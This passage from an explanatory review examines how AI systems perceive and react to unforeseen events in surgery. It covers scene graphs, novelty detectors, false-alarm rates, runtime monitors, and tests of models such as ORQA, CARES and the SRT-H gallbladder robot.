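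A graph can also cover the whole room. *4D-OR* (2022) introduced this use with ten simulated knee replacements recorded by six depth cameras. *MM-OR* (2025) added sound, speech and robot logs, again from simulated operations. Henriques and colleagues see a serious research gap in the fact that models of the room are trained mostly on simulations, while models of the surgical field are trained on real video. Simulated knee replacements probably include little of the confusion that follows a real collapse.

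A graph built from these cameras would have no node for gas in a vein, because the cameras cannot show it. *CAI4CAI* (2019) had already argued that images alone limit what an AI system can extract from a procedure. *Multimodal Semantic Scene Graphs for Holistic Modeling of Surgical Procedures* (2021) proposed adding devices and their data to the same graph as the people. Such a graph could record that the gas pump is running and the blood pressure is falling while the hook is cutting a vein.

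### From a scene to an explanation or a movement

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. Özsoy and colleagues built one for operating rooms, called ORQA. One encoder turns camera images into lists of numbers, another does the same for three-dimensional point clouds, and a third for sound. Learned linear layers convert these lists to the format in which a language model represents words. Speech transcripts and robot logs enter as text. The language model then generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

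$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x)$$

Here $x$ stands for all the inputs, including the question, and the probability of each token $y_t$ depends on $x$ and on the tokens already written.

To train the model, the team used templates to turn the labels of four datasets into 100 million question-and-answer pairs, then selected one million, favouring those with uncommon answers. They also randomly left out each kind of input half of the time to make the model less dependent on any one of them. General-purpose models from early 2025 could often explain what a breach of sterility is, but on the team's test they scored about the same as a program that always gave the most common answer.

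ORQA can write out a scene graph before it answers. Özsoy and colleagues argue that staff could then trace an answer to the objects it is based on, and a nurse can compare the graph's triplets with the room. However, the same model produces both the graph and the answer from the same images, so the graph is not independent evidence. The answer is also not guaranteed to follow from the graph.

A vision-language-action model outputs movements instead of sentences. *FrankenBot* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers train a pretrained vision-language model further on recorded robot tasks until it produces actions directly from an instruction and a camera image. One common technique divides each direction of movement into a few hundred steps and treats each step as a token, so "four millimetres to the left" becomes part of the model's vocabulary. The robot carries out the movements,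 the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats.

Such a model has no list of preconditions like the ring planner's, so an engineer cannot look up why the arm moved, and the model will output some movement for any image. Some designs, such as the surgical system SRT-H, therefore use an upper model to state the next step in words and a lower one to carry it out. A person can then at least read the instruction and correct it.

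### Weighing the carbon dioxide signals

ORQA receives no vital signs, so it could not diagnose an embolism. A model that received them, along with the endoscopic video and the state of the gas pump, would have been useful in a case described in *An abrupt decrease in arterial blood pressure* (Wang, Bao and Man, 2023). During the keyhole removal of an adrenal gland, the patient's blood pressure fell abruptly while exhaled carbon dioxide and oxygen saturation stayed stable. The anaesthetists suspected bleeding, a dose of adrenaline had no effect, and the surgeons stopped cutting to seal any bleeding vessel. A video model could check the view for blood within seconds, and its absence would be evidence against bleeding.

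Bayes' theorem describes how such evidence should add up. For embolism $E$ against bleeding $B$, and signals $s_i$ that are independent once the cause is fixed,

$$\frac{P(E\mid s_1,\dots,s_n)}{P(B\mid s_1,\dots,s_n)}=\frac{P(E)}{P(B)}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(s_i\mid E)}{P(s_i\mid B)}$$

This example uses invented values for a patient like the one Li and colleagues described. If bleeding causes a sudden fall in blood pressure 50 times as often as embolism does, the odds of embolism against bleeding start at 1 to 50. The low oxygen saturation might multiply them by 10, the absence of visible blood by another 10, and the steady carbon dioxide by a quarter. The odds are then 1 to 2, so if these are the only candidates, the probability of an embolism is one in three, which is probably high enough to justify stopping the gas. The steady carbon dioxide prevented the written rule from applying, but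 here it only lowers the odds of an embolism.

A learned model can approximate such weights and learn where signals overlap if it has enough examples, but the British survey recorded only four embolisms. The ordinary effects of the gas make the task harder. *Carbon dioxide laparoscopic technology* notes that the inflated abdomen pushes up the diaphragm and raises airway pressure, and that carbon dioxide can build up in the blood. The jump in exhaled carbon dioxide in *Massive Carbon Dioxide Embolism During Laparoscopic Liver Resection* might therefore have passed for ordinary absorption if it had not been so sudden and the oxygen saturation had not fallen to 85%.

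A language model could present its reasoning as text. *AnesTRACE* (2026), a benchmark for AI decisions during anaesthesia, instructs models to separate observed findings from possible causes, to state their uncertainty and not to invent missing results. An anaesthetist could quickly check the separated findings against the monitor. The instruction does not ensure that the stated uncertainty is accurate.

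### Why a classifier can be confident about something new

The softmax divides a total of 1 among a classifier's classes, with no share left over for "none of these". Suppose a classifier with the three classes "normal ventilation", "disconnected tube" and "embolism" receives the signals of an apnoea test, in which airway pressure, exhaled volume and carbon dioxide all vanish. If the three logits are 0, 7 and 1, the softmax assigns 99.7% to a disconnected tube. This figure measures only how much better that class fits than the other two.

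Confidence can even increase as an input becomes stranger. The gap between two logits is a linear function of the features:

$$z_a-z_b=(w_a-w_b)^\top h+(b_a-b_b)$$

Here $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the rows of $W$ for the two classes. If an unusual input doubles the length of the feature vector without changing its direction, the gap roughly doubles. With two classes, a gap of 3.5 gives 97% confidence and a gap of 7 gives 99.9%. Training does not correct this, because it adjusts the output only at the training examples. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) likewise attribute the high confidence of segmentation models on unfamiliar objects to the lack of an explicit mechanism for unknown inputs, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*.

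The apnoea test poses a further problem, which Hodge and colleagues call the feature gap: two things can differ in meaning yet share the features a model has learned. Doctors often carry out the test by disconnecting the ventilator, so no analysis of the three signals could distinguish it from an accidental disconnection. The system would need another input, such as the doctor's order in the patient's record.

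### Four measures of novelty

The simplest measure of novelty uses the highest softmax value:

$$u(x)=1-\max_c p_c(x)$$

It needs no extra computation and is high when the model's probabilities are split between classes. In the apnoea test it would be only 0.003, so it misses the confident errors that Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier call silent failures.

A second measure ignores the probabilities and asks how far the features are from those of the training data. The usual formula is the Mahalanobis distance:

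$$d(x)=\min_c\sqrt{(h-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)}$$

The mean $\mu_c$ is the centre of class $c$ in the training data, and $\Sigma$ describes how the features vary around these centres. The result is the distance to the nearest known class in units of the usual spread. It can be large even when the softmax is confident, but it reflects only differences that the network's features preserve. A network trained to find instruments may discard tissue colour, in which case an unusually pale organ would not change the distance.

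An ensemble consists of $M$ networks that engineers train separately, usually from different random starting values. Their disagreement is

$$I(x)=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H\big(p^{(m)}\big),\qquad H(p)=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$$

The entropy $H$ is high when a network spreads its probability over several classes, and $\bar p$ is the average of the networks' outputs. The disagreement is high when some networks assign nearly all their probability to an embolism and others to bleeding. It is zero when every network gives each cause 50%, because the outputs are identical even though the case is ambiguous. Networks trained on the same recordings can also be wrong about the same cases. Hodge and colleagues consider ensembles inadequate for most safety-critical uses at run time, but acceptable for testing and for systems with low safety requirements.

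Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of one. It needs $n$ calibration cases, which have known labels and played no part in training. Each gets the score $s_i=1-p_{y_i}(x_i)$, which is high if the model gave the true label a low probability. Let $q$ be the $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest of these scores. For a new case, the method returns every label that scores no worse than $q$:

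$$\Gamma(x)=\{y:1-p_y(x)\le q\},\qquad P\big(Y\in\Gamma(X)\big)\ge 1-\alpha$$

With 999 calibration cases and $\alpha=0.05$, $q$ is the 950th smallest score, and the set has at least a 95% probability of containing the true label. If the set contains several labels, the prediction is ambiguous. An empty set means that no label fits as well as the true labels usually did in calibration.

This guarantee holds for any network, however inaccurate, but it requires exchangeability, which means that the calibration cases and the new case are equally likely to occur in any order. A different hospital or camera usually breaks this assumption, and so does an unforeseen event. The guarantee also holds only on average over all cases. If 1 case in 1,000 is an embolism, the sets could omit "embolism" every time it was the right answer and still meet the 95% guarantee. In the apnoea test, the set would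 most likely contain only "disconnected tube".

No measure is best everywhere. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 of them on four collections of everyday images. Measures based on probabilities were best at finding ordinary mistakes. With convolutional networks, an older type of image model, measures based on logits did well on slightly unfamiliar images, while those based on features improved relative to the others as the images became more unfamiliar. Vision transformers, another type of model, produced a different ranking. The medical imaging benchmarks they cite also had conflicting results. In one, no measure beat the highest softmax value across all sources of failure. In another, feature-based measures did best. A designer therefore has to choose a measure without knowing how unfamiliar an unforeseen event will be.

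### Unfamiliar inputs and unsafe ones

Hodge and colleagues reviewed novelty detection for autonomous systems, drawing most of their examples from vehicles and robots. They expect it to be a vital part of any safety architecture but conclude that significant problems must be solved before anyone can guarantee safety in an open environment. Detectors are much better at recognising plainly foreign inputs than inputs that resemble the training data but mean something different, as in the apnoea test and the case of Li's patient. Making a detector more sensitive to subtle differences tends to make it less robust to noise.

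An unfamiliar input may also be harmless. The review describes a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. It should work just as well under a black ceiling, but a general novelty detector would probably flag the change. New drapes in an operating room could trigger a similar needless alarm. Conversely, a dangerous input can look familiar, either because the training data included too few examples like it or because the model learned them badly.

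Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety, since a system that is right 99% of the time can cause serious harm in the remaining 1%. They want developers to specify a maximum false alarm rate at a given detection rate, and to study how a detector's errors affect the whole system. They also found that few papers report computing times and even fewer report the worst case. If a gas valve has to close within five seconds, an average time is not enough to establish that it always will.

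### Rare events and false alarms

Suppose a dangerous event occurs in 1 of 1,000 operations. A detector raises an alarm in 95% of the operations with the event (its sensitivity) and stays silent in 95% of those without it (its specificity). In 100,000 operations, the event occurs 100 times and the detector catches it 95 times. It also raises a false alarm in 5% of the other 99,900 operations, or 4,995 times. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, about 1.9%, are true.

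The result depends heavily on how common the event is. *Gynaecological Laparoscopy Surgery Complicated Into CO2 Embolism, Cardiac Arrest and Severe ARDS* cites 15 carbon dioxide embolisms in 113,253 gynaecological keyhole operations, but an incidence of up to 17% when surgeons remove a vein with an endoscope. *Beyond Reported Rates* puts pneumothorax, air or gas around the lung, at about 0.18% in gynaecological keyhole surgery. The same detector would perform as follows in 100,000 operations of each kind:

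| Event | Frequency | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embolism, vein removal | 17% | 16,150 | 4,150 | 80% |
| Pneumothorax, gynaecological surgery | 0.18% | 171 | 4,991 | 3.3% |
| Embolism, gynaecological surgery | 0.013% | 13 | 4,999 | 0.25% |

Whether an alarm is useful also depends on how the event is defined. In a study that the embolism report cites, sensitive monitoring found gas signals in every hysterectomy, all minor and without effect on the circulation. An alarm that sounded for any gas would have been correct in every operation but of no use to the clinicians.

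In the first example, half of the alarms would be true if the detector raised a false alarm in only about 1 of 1,050 uneventful operations. Even a modest specificity of 95% per operation is hard to achieve if the detector makes a new decision every minute. Over a two-hour operation, it could raise a false alarm in only 0.04% of the checks, assuming independent errors. Ten such detectors, each for a different event, would together raise false alarms in 40% of uneventful operations.

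Requiring a second, equally accurate detector to confirm each alarm raises the share of true alarms from 1.9% to 27%, but the pair misses about ten of the 100 events instead of five. These figures again assume independent errors. Whether 27% is good enough depends on what the alarm triggers. An anaesthetist can reasonably check a pressure trace four times for one real event, but closing the gas valve four times would be much harder to justify.

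### Combining learned parts with written rules

A hybrid system can use learned perception to supply facts to a logic planner, as the ring robot might if a neural network replaced its camera software. *A general framework for applying machine learning techniques in operating room* (Bianchi, De Santis and colleagues, 2018) proposed three layers for finding errors in keyhole surgery, in which sensor processing feeds pattern recognition, which feeds an expert system. With this division, engineers don't need to write rules about pixels, and the decisions stay in a form they can read and formally verify. The logic can also reveal some errors of perception. Hodge and colleagues describe a design in which neural networks update a description of the situation and a reasoning component checks it against constraints. For example, if the network classifies the gallbladder as removed and later as in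 place, one of the two classifications must be wrong.

Perception errors that violate no constraint still reach the planner as facts. Converting labels into facts also discards uncertainty, because labels with 51% and 99% probability both become "true". A planner that accepts probabilities avoids this loss, but it still has no category for an event that neither the labels nor the rules include.

Another design leaves the decisions to a learned controller and puts a runtime monitor around it. In one version that Hodge and colleagues describe, the monitor computes which states the system could reach within a short time and hands over to a simpler safety controller if any of them is unsafe:

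$$u=\begin{cases}u_{\text{learned}} & \text{if } R_T(\hat x,u_{\text{learned}})\cap U=\varnothing\\[2pt] u_{\text{safe}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\hat x$ is the estimated state of the patient and the devices, $R_T$ is the set of states reachable within time $T$, and $U$ is the set of unsafe states. Engineers then have to verify only the monitor, the safety controller and the switch between them, not the neural network. They still have to find a safe fallback. For some systems, including an experimental suturing robot, the fallback is to return control to the surgeon.

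The monitor's weak point is $\hat x$, which often comes from the same sensors the controller uses. Suppose a learned controller doses a drug that supports blood pressure, and the monitor intervenes if the mean pressure could fall below 60 mmHg. The sensor on the arterial line has to be level with the heart. If it slips 30 centimetres lower, it reads about 22 mmHg too high, so a dangerously low pressure of 55 mmHg reads as 77. The controller then lowers the dose, and the monitor allows it. If the controller and monitor each failed in 1 of 100 cases for unrelated reasons, both would fail in 1 of 10,000. With a shared cause, the rate of joint failure can be as high as 1 in 100. A blood pressure cuff on the arm would give the monitor an independent reading, though a slower one.

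A third design starts with fixed checks and escalates to larger models when these are not enough. At the start of a task, FrankenBot uses a large vision-language model to write the plan and the code for simple checks. The checks compare objects' actual and expected positions, much like the measure of surprise that Dahn and colleagues proposed. The prewritten code corrects simple deviations. If that fails, a small language model on the local computer rearranges the plan, and if the problem is more complex, a large model in the cloud makes a new plan.

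Wang and colleagues tested the design on a robot arm at a table. It recovered from 97% of the predictable problems (with an average delay of 0.3 seconds), 90% of the moderately difficult ones (3.0 seconds) and 78% of the complex ones (20.9 seconds). On the predictable problems, consulting the large model every time took 11.6 seconds and was no more successful. The percentages are only a rough guide, because the paper describes ten trials for each type of problem but reports rates such as 95%, which ten trials cannot produce.

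Escalation avoids most of a large model's delay and is less narrow than fixed checks alone, but it begins only when the first level detects a problem. If that level monitored only exhaled carbon dioxide, the case of Li's patient would never reach the large model. In FrankenBot, the same model writes the checks and replans after they fail, so the same omission may occur in both. Twenty seconds is a long time when gas is entering a vein, so a version for the operating room would have to stop the gas before consulting the large model.

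## Tests on recorded operations and patient data

Most evidence about machine awareness in the operating room comes from recordings. Researchers build a system using some of the recordings, run it on the rest, and compare its output with experts' labels. This is cheap and puts no patient at risk, but the recordings mostly show what usually happens in surgery.

### High accuracy on familiar operations

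*State-of-the-art of situation recognition systems for intraoperative procedures* (Junger, Frommer and Burgert, 2022) compared 52 systems that recognise the stage of an operation, described in papers published between 2010 and early 2020. Reported accuracy ranged from 64.5% to 96%, and 18 systems reached 90% or more.

The systems covered a narrow range of operations. Gallbladder removal was the subject of 21 and cataract surgery of 11, and both are highly standardised procedures. Several teams had recordings of only ten operations, and no team had tested its system extensively during live surgery. Junger and colleagues doubted that the systems would work with other operations or sensors, since each seemed to have been built for one procedure. The highest score, 96%, came from a system that applied written rules to activities annotated by hand, and such annotations are not available in an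 operating room.

Accuracy at recognising phases is also weak evidence that a system can recognise emergencies. A system could correctly report "dissection" throughout a gas embolism and get a perfect score without detecting the embolism. Only one system in the review recognised states such as risky situations, and it was tested in simulation.

Since then, researchers have built models that answer many kinds of questions about an operation, tried to detect surgical errors directly, and tested systems on image faults and datasets left out of training. The scores are lower than in earlier work, largely because the tests are harder.

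### A model for the whole operating room

Özsoy and colleagues tested their operating room model, ORQA, on 10,000 questions from 23 tasks. Some questions are about the present, such as which tools are in use or how far the surgeon is from the tool cart. Others require projection, such as naming the robot's next step or estimating how many seconds remain until an action begins. The questions come from four public collections, and no operation appears in both the training and the test set.

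| Collection | What it contains | Labelled moments | Sampling weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVOR | Real operating room, ceiling cameras | 732 | 10% |
| 4D-OR | Simulated knee replacements | 6,734 | 20% |
| EgoSurgery | Real operations, cameras on surgeons' heads | 15,437 | 30% |
| MM-OR | Simulated robotic knee replacements | 92,983 | 40% |

Each answer earns up to 1 point, and some tasks give partial credit, such as half a point for a count of the people in the room that is off by one. ORQA averaged 0.559, compared with 0.249 for GPT-4.1, 0.215 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.180 for GPT-4o. Always giving the most common answer earned 0.191. The general models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

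ORQA was better at listing the people and objects present (0.674) than at naming the current action (0.547) or locating an object in the image (0.429). The team also trained a specialist model for each of seven tasks. ORQA scored slightly higher than the specialists on five tasks and slightly lower on two, but the confidence intervals overlapped on all seven. Combining the tasks in one model therefore reduced accuracy little or not at all, though neither approach was reliable.

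Additional signals helped ORQA less than one might expect. It still scored 0.558 without sound and three-dimensional point clouds. A version that kept a record of earlier scenes improved only modestly.

To test ORQA on unseen settings, the team left each of the four collections out of training in turn and tested the model on the one left out. ORQA always did better than the general model it was built from, both before any training on the new collection and after 100 or 1,000 steps of it. Özsoy and colleagues call its performance before that training moderate and attribute this to unfamiliar labelling conventions. That is plausible, since two collections may have different names for the same action, but the score doesn't distinguish naming differences from failures to recognise what happened. The test may also have been easier than a move to a new hospital, because the model could still train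 on similar material. When the team left out MM-OR, for example, the model still trained on the simulated knee replacements in 4D-OR.

The labels for the sterility questions come from MM-OR, so every breach was simulated. The team also favored uncommon answers, so breaches are more frequent in the test than in real surgery. Even a high score would therefore not show what share of the model's alarms would be true in a hospital.

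### Cooperating models that look for errors

Low, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *CARES*, had several copies of a vision-language model look for surgical errors. They tested this on 20 videos of suturing during robotic prostate surgery, each from a different patient, which they labelled under the supervision of two urologists. The videos contain 915 errors of six types. Of these, 351 involve needle handling. Only 14, lasting about 16 seconds in total, involve tissue handling, which covers damage from excessive force or poor stabilisation.

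CARES examines ten-second clips. For each type of error, it adds two scores from 1 to 3, one for how hard the error is to detect and one for how much harm it could do. The sum determines whether the prompts tell the model to imitate a resident, a fully trained surgeon or an expert. Three copies of the model then examine the timing, the instruments' positions and the surgical technique, and each decides whether the error is present. CARES reports an error if the weighted sum of the votes exceeds a threshold. The model was not trained on examples of surgical errors.

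The average balanced accuracy was 56.2% on an older dataset and 53.1% on the new one. Balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity and specificity, so random guessing scores 50%. At 53.1%, a system that detected 60% of the erroneous clips would also flag about 54% of the clean ones.

On the simpler question of whether a clip contains any error, CARES reached 59.1% on the older dataset and 55.9% on the new one, while SEDMamba, a model trained on labelled errors, reached 62.2% and 60.3%. Given these results, Low and colleagues are generous in describing CARES as competitive with trained models. The comparison on the new dataset is also uncertain because the test set for trained models contains only four patients, and the paper reports two different F1 scores (another measure of accuracy) for SEDMamba there, 59.8 and 63.3.

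For tissue-handling errors, the type that most directly injures a patient, CARES had a balanced accuracy of 49.7% on the new dataset, no better than guessing, and 60.1% on the older one. The 49.7% figure is imprecise because the new videos had only 14 examples.

The elaborate prompting improved the results only a little. On the new dataset, a single model with a plain prompt scored 49.8%, just over three points below the full system. Asking it to reason step by step, without medical guidance, lowered the score to 48.3%. The three copies also share the same visual network, so if that network misses a slipping needle, none of them can account for it.

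### Perception or reasoning

A system can make an error because it perceived the scene wrongly or because it drew the wrong conclusion from what it perceived. Researchers can separate these causes by making perception more accurate while changing as little else as possible. If the answers improve, perception was limiting the system. The first three comparisons in the table come from Junger and colleagues, and the last comes from a 2026 study.

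| Task | Automatic perception | Better perception |
|---|---|---|
| Phases of cataract surgery | 82.8% (video) | 98.6% (instruments labelled by hand) |
| Phases of gallbladder removal | 68.1% (video) | 88.9% (video plus instruments labelled by hand) |
| Phases of emergency trauma care | 41.1% (sound) | 79.1% (speech transcribed by hand) |
| Questions about three kinds of surgery | 63.6% (general image network) | 73.7% (network trained on surgical images) |

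Perception was clearly a major source of error in all four, but the gains from hand labelling may overstate its role. A person who labels an instrument already understands the scene, and knowing exactly which instruments are in use is almost enough to identify the phase of the operation.

The last comparison is from *Remembering to Reason* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Its system, MemSurg, keeps a record of each sampled frame of an operation, with the objects, their positions, how much they are moving and a short written summary. When someone asks about the current frame, MemSurg retrieves up to 50 preceding records. For questions about the phase or step, it instead retrieves all earlier records of the objects now in view. A language model receives these records with the current image and chooses from a list of answers.

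The tests used recordings of prostate, pituitary and gallbladder surgery. GPT-4o answered 41.2% of the questions correctly from the image alone, 53.1% with prompts designed for surgery, and 63.6% with the memory. Adding the surgical image network raised the share of objects MemSurg classified correctly from 68.3% to 78.9%, and the share of correct answers to 73.7%. The rise in correct answers may not be due only to better classification, because the network also decides whether an object is the same one as in an earlier frame.

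In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues found errors that perception did not cause. They kept the stored observations the same and changed only which of them the language model received. For questions about the current frame, accuracy was 61.9% with the recent records alone, 52.3% with the object histories alone, and 55.7% with both, so additional context can make answers worse.

MemSurg showed some evidence of transfer between types of surgery. It had learned to classify objects only from prostate surgery, yet its accuracy on gallbladder surgery was only about five points lower than on prostate surgery. But Zhang and colleagues ran each configuration only once. The correct answer was also always among the options, so the test cannot show whether the system would recognise that an event matches none of them. MemSurg also scales its motion scores using the whole video, including the part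 after the question, which would be impossible during an operation.

The distinction determines what an engineer should fix. A system whose camera cannot show gas in a vein needs an ultrasound probe, and a better language model will not help. But a system may not need another sensor if it has every reading from the patient Li and colleagues described and still rules out an embolism because his exhaled carbon dioxide is steady.

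### Blurred and compressed video

Surgical video can get worse during an operation, and a segmentation network may then draw the wrong outline of an instrument with high confidence. Pham, Cao and Huynh (2026), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, built an external monitor to detect such failures. It computes 22 quantities from the image and the outline, including the network's confidence, the outline's shape, the outline's change since the previous frame and the image's sharpness. A learned classifier combines them into a risk score.

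The team used ten recorded sequences of robotic surgery, seven for training and calibration and three for testing. They altered the frames with noise, JPEG compression, two kinds of blur, and changes in brightness and contrast, each at five strengths. They mention smoke as a hazard of real surgery but did not test it.

The team trained the monitor on five faults and tested it on the sixth, which was unfamiliar to it. Its average AUROC was 0.814. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct outline, so guessing gives 0.5. The entropy of the network's output, a standard measure of uncertainty, reached only 0.481.

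A monitor could score well simply by detecting poor images, so Pham and colleagues compared failed and correct outlines among altered frames only. The AUROC was 0.946, but this is somewhat inflated because stronger alterations cause more failures, and a monitor can therefore score better by recognising how strongly a frame was altered. Among frames altered equally strongly, the AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.86, which is good evidence that the monitor detects more than poor image quality.

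False alarms are a bigger problem. At medium strength, the monitor flagged 40.4% of the correct outlines. At 25 frames per second, that would mean about ten false alarms every second unless designers grouped them. A single threshold that missed 10% of failures overall missed half of the failures under the mildest alterations. With a separate threshold for each strength, the monitor missed about 10% at each strength, but false alarms at the mildest strength rose from 12.8% to 58.7%. An operating-room camera doesn't measure how strongly its image has deteriorated, so a real monitor would have to estimate that first.

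The monitor's advantage over entropy also depends on the network. On SAM2, a general segmentation model, entropy did better than the monitor, with an AUROC of 0.988 against 0.930. The evidence from unaltered video is limited. The network failed badly in only 14 of 825 test frames, and the confidence interval for the monitor's AUROC ran from 0.48 to 0.99, which includes the 0.5 expected from guessing.

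### Novelty detectors and the colour of an artefact

In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 novelty detectors on skin photographs, chest X-rays and images of industrial parts. Most detectors did worse on small, hard-to-detect artefacts when these differed in colour from the region that the classifier had learned to examine, although one would expect stranger-looking artefacts to be easier to find. On the skin photographs, where that region is a reddish lesion, a detector using the Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black.

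Red and black ink might appear in different kinds of photograph, so the team also changed the colour of artefacts within the same image, and the effect remained. As a further check, the team used the chest X-rays. With networks trained to recognise an enlarged heart, which appears bright, the detector found bright squares better than dark ones. When the team darkened the heart in all the training images, the detector became better at finding dark squares.

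This is probably because the training images already vary considerably in colour. The Mahalanobis distance measures differences relative to the usual spread, so even a large colour change may barely increase the score. Removing the directions most sensitive to colour reduced the gap for several detectors. Varying the colours during training did not reliably help, and strong variation lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points.

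The title refers to a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit. Most detectors became less accurate but did not fail completely. On average, detectors that use a network's internal features lost 7.1 points of AUROC on the skin photographs, while those that use its output lost 1.5. The artefacts they missed could still do harm, because purple ink lowered the skin classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage points and black ink lowered it by 9.

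Anthony and colleagues did not test surgical video. If the effect also occurs there, a detector attached to a network that analyzes images of red tissue might flag unusual bleeding more readily than a dark fragment of a broken instrument.

### Why planted faults are seldom unforeseen events

A blurred image of a grasper is a changed form, because the grasper is still there and its correct outline has not moved. Researchers can therefore reuse the original labels, which makes artificial faults convenient for testing. However, these tests cover only faults that someone thought of and could write a program to produce. Leaving one fault out of training makes it new to the monitor, but the monitor's task is still to decide whether an instrument's outline is wrong.

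An unforeseen event can require an answer that the system doesn't have. Blurring operating-room videos would only make a system trained on the originals recognise familiar events in poor images. But if the system were given a recording of an apnoea test from intensive care, it would have no correct label to return, even if the signals were clear. One of the tests by Anthony and colleagues is closer to the second case. They trained classifiers on images of pills and metal nuts with certain defects, then added images with ink marks, a defect that the classifiers had no category for. However, there were only 34 such images, and the detectors only had to flag them as unfamiliar, not decide what to do.

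Real rare events would make a better test, but few recordings contain them, and someone has to recognise such an event before anyone can label it. If a system detected an embolism that the clinicians had missed, the test would count this as a false alarm.

### What happens after the machine acts

A recording cannot show what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Suppose engineers test an automatic gas valve on the recording of Li's patient, and the program issues the command to close the valve two minutes before the team stopped the gas. In the recording, the gas keeps flowing and the blood pressure keeps falling. Engineers can measure how early the program issued the command, but they cannot find out whether closing the valve would have prevented the collapse or caused the surgeon to lose the view and cut a vessel.

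A purely advisory system has the same problem when clinicians respond to signs similar to those it uses. If an anaesthetist recognises that a patient's blood pressure is about to fall and prevents the fall, the recording won't show one, so a correct prediction counts as a false alarm.

Statisticians can sometimes estimate the effect of a different decision from past cases in which clinicians happened to make that decision. A common estimate is

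$$\hat V=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\mu(a_i\mid s_i)}\,r_i$$

For each of $n$ recorded cases, $s_i$ is the situation, $a_i$ the clinicians' action and $r_i$ a score for the outcome. The probability that clinicians choose this action in this situation is $\mu$, and the probability that the machine would is $\pi$. Cases count for more when the clinicians acted as the machine would have, especially if clinicians rarely act that way.

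If clinicians immediately closed the gas valve in 1 of 50 comparable cases and the machine would always do so, each of those cases gets a weight of 50 and the others get zero. An estimate from 200 recordings would then rest on about four patients. If no clinician closed the valve immediately, the recordings contain no information about the result of doing so. The method also requires data on everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. If the surgeon said "I've hit a vein" and no microphone recorded it, the estimate may be wrong. For a controller that makes a new decision every few seconds, the method multiplies the weights for successive decisions together, and the estimate soon becomes too imprecise to use.

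A video model can also generate the missing continuation. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Are Surgeons from Surgical World Models?*, gave Veo-3, a video model with no special training on surgery, single frames from 50 clips of six operations and had it generate the next eight seconds. Two surgeons from the relevant specialty then rated each video from 1 to 5, using the real continuation as a reference.

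The videos looked convincing but became medically implausible within seconds. For keyhole removal of the womb, the visual rating was 3.72 after one second and still 3.56 after eight. Over the same period, the rating for instrument movement fell from 3.36 to 1.78, and for tissue response from 3.06 to 1.64. In pituitary surgery, the rating for whether the actions had a sensible surgical purpose was only 1.13 after eight seconds. Chen and colleagues also gave the model the stage of the operation, but this did not consistently improve the ratings.

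Newer models, or models trained on surgical video, may do better. Until models predict accurately how tissue responds, engineers cannot use generated video to judge an action. If a generated video showed a robot cutting a vein and no blood appeared, that would not be evidence that the cut was safe.

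## Experiments with robots on models, animal tissue and simulators

When a robot works on an organ or in a simulator, its actions change what happens next, so researchers can observe the consequences of its decisions, which they can't do with a recording. If the gripper misses the gallbladder, for example, the organ stays where it was and the robot has to adjust its next action. Researchers have run such experiments on suture pads, pig organs, live rabbits and simulated operating rooms. They chose most of the disturbances themselves, so the results depend heavily on which ones they thought to try.

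### SRT-H and the eight gallbladders

In *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a research version of the da Vinci robot clipped and cut the two tubes that connect a gallbladder to the body. It completed the task without human intervention on all eight pig gallbladders tested, none of which had been used in its training.

The task has 17 steps. The robot grasps the neck of the gallbladder, places three clips on the left tube (usually the cystic duct) and cuts between them. It then does the same to the right tube (usually the cystic artery). After each clip or cut, the instrument returns to a home position.

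*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, describes a surgical robot controlled by two learned models, a high-level policy and a low-level policy. Every three seconds, the high-level policy processes the last five endoscope images and produces a task instruction such as "place second clip on left tube", a corrective instruction such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a correction flag. The low-level policy receives the corrective instruction if the flag is true and the task instruction otherwise. It combines that instruction with images from the endoscope and from two small cameras on the instruments, and generates about two seconds of movement.

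*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data, which come from 34 pig organs. Two research assistants recorded about 13,188 ordinary demonstrations and 5,155 recoveries. For a recovery, the operator put the instruments in a bad position, as if the robot had missed a grasp, and then recorded the correction. Each recording had a flag, false for ordinary demonstrations and true for recoveries, so the model could learn what a failure looks like. To reuse each organ many times, the assistants used clips that did not lock and closed the scissors only partway until the last repetition.

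The recoveries matter because small failure rates add up over 17 steps. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, and the robot corrects a failed step with probability $r$, the chance of completing the whole sequence is

$$P=\big(p+(1-p)\,r\big)^{17}$$

assuming that the steps are independent. With $p=0.95$ and no recovery, $P$ is only 42%. If the robot corrects nine failures in ten, $P$ rises to 92%. ZME Science reports that SRT-H corrected itself about six times per procedure, so it would probably have completed few of the eight without this ability.

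The high-level policy chose the right next step 97% of the time and set the flag correctly 95% of the time, but it chose the right correction from 18 possible movements only 70% of the time. The robot could still succeed because most of these errors are reversible. If it moves a gripper slightly the wrong way, it can try again three seconds later. In one video on the project page for *SRT-H* (2025), the clip applier reaches for both tubes and the high-level policy redirects it to one. The same correction would be useless after the scissors had cut the wrong tube, because a cut can't be reversed.

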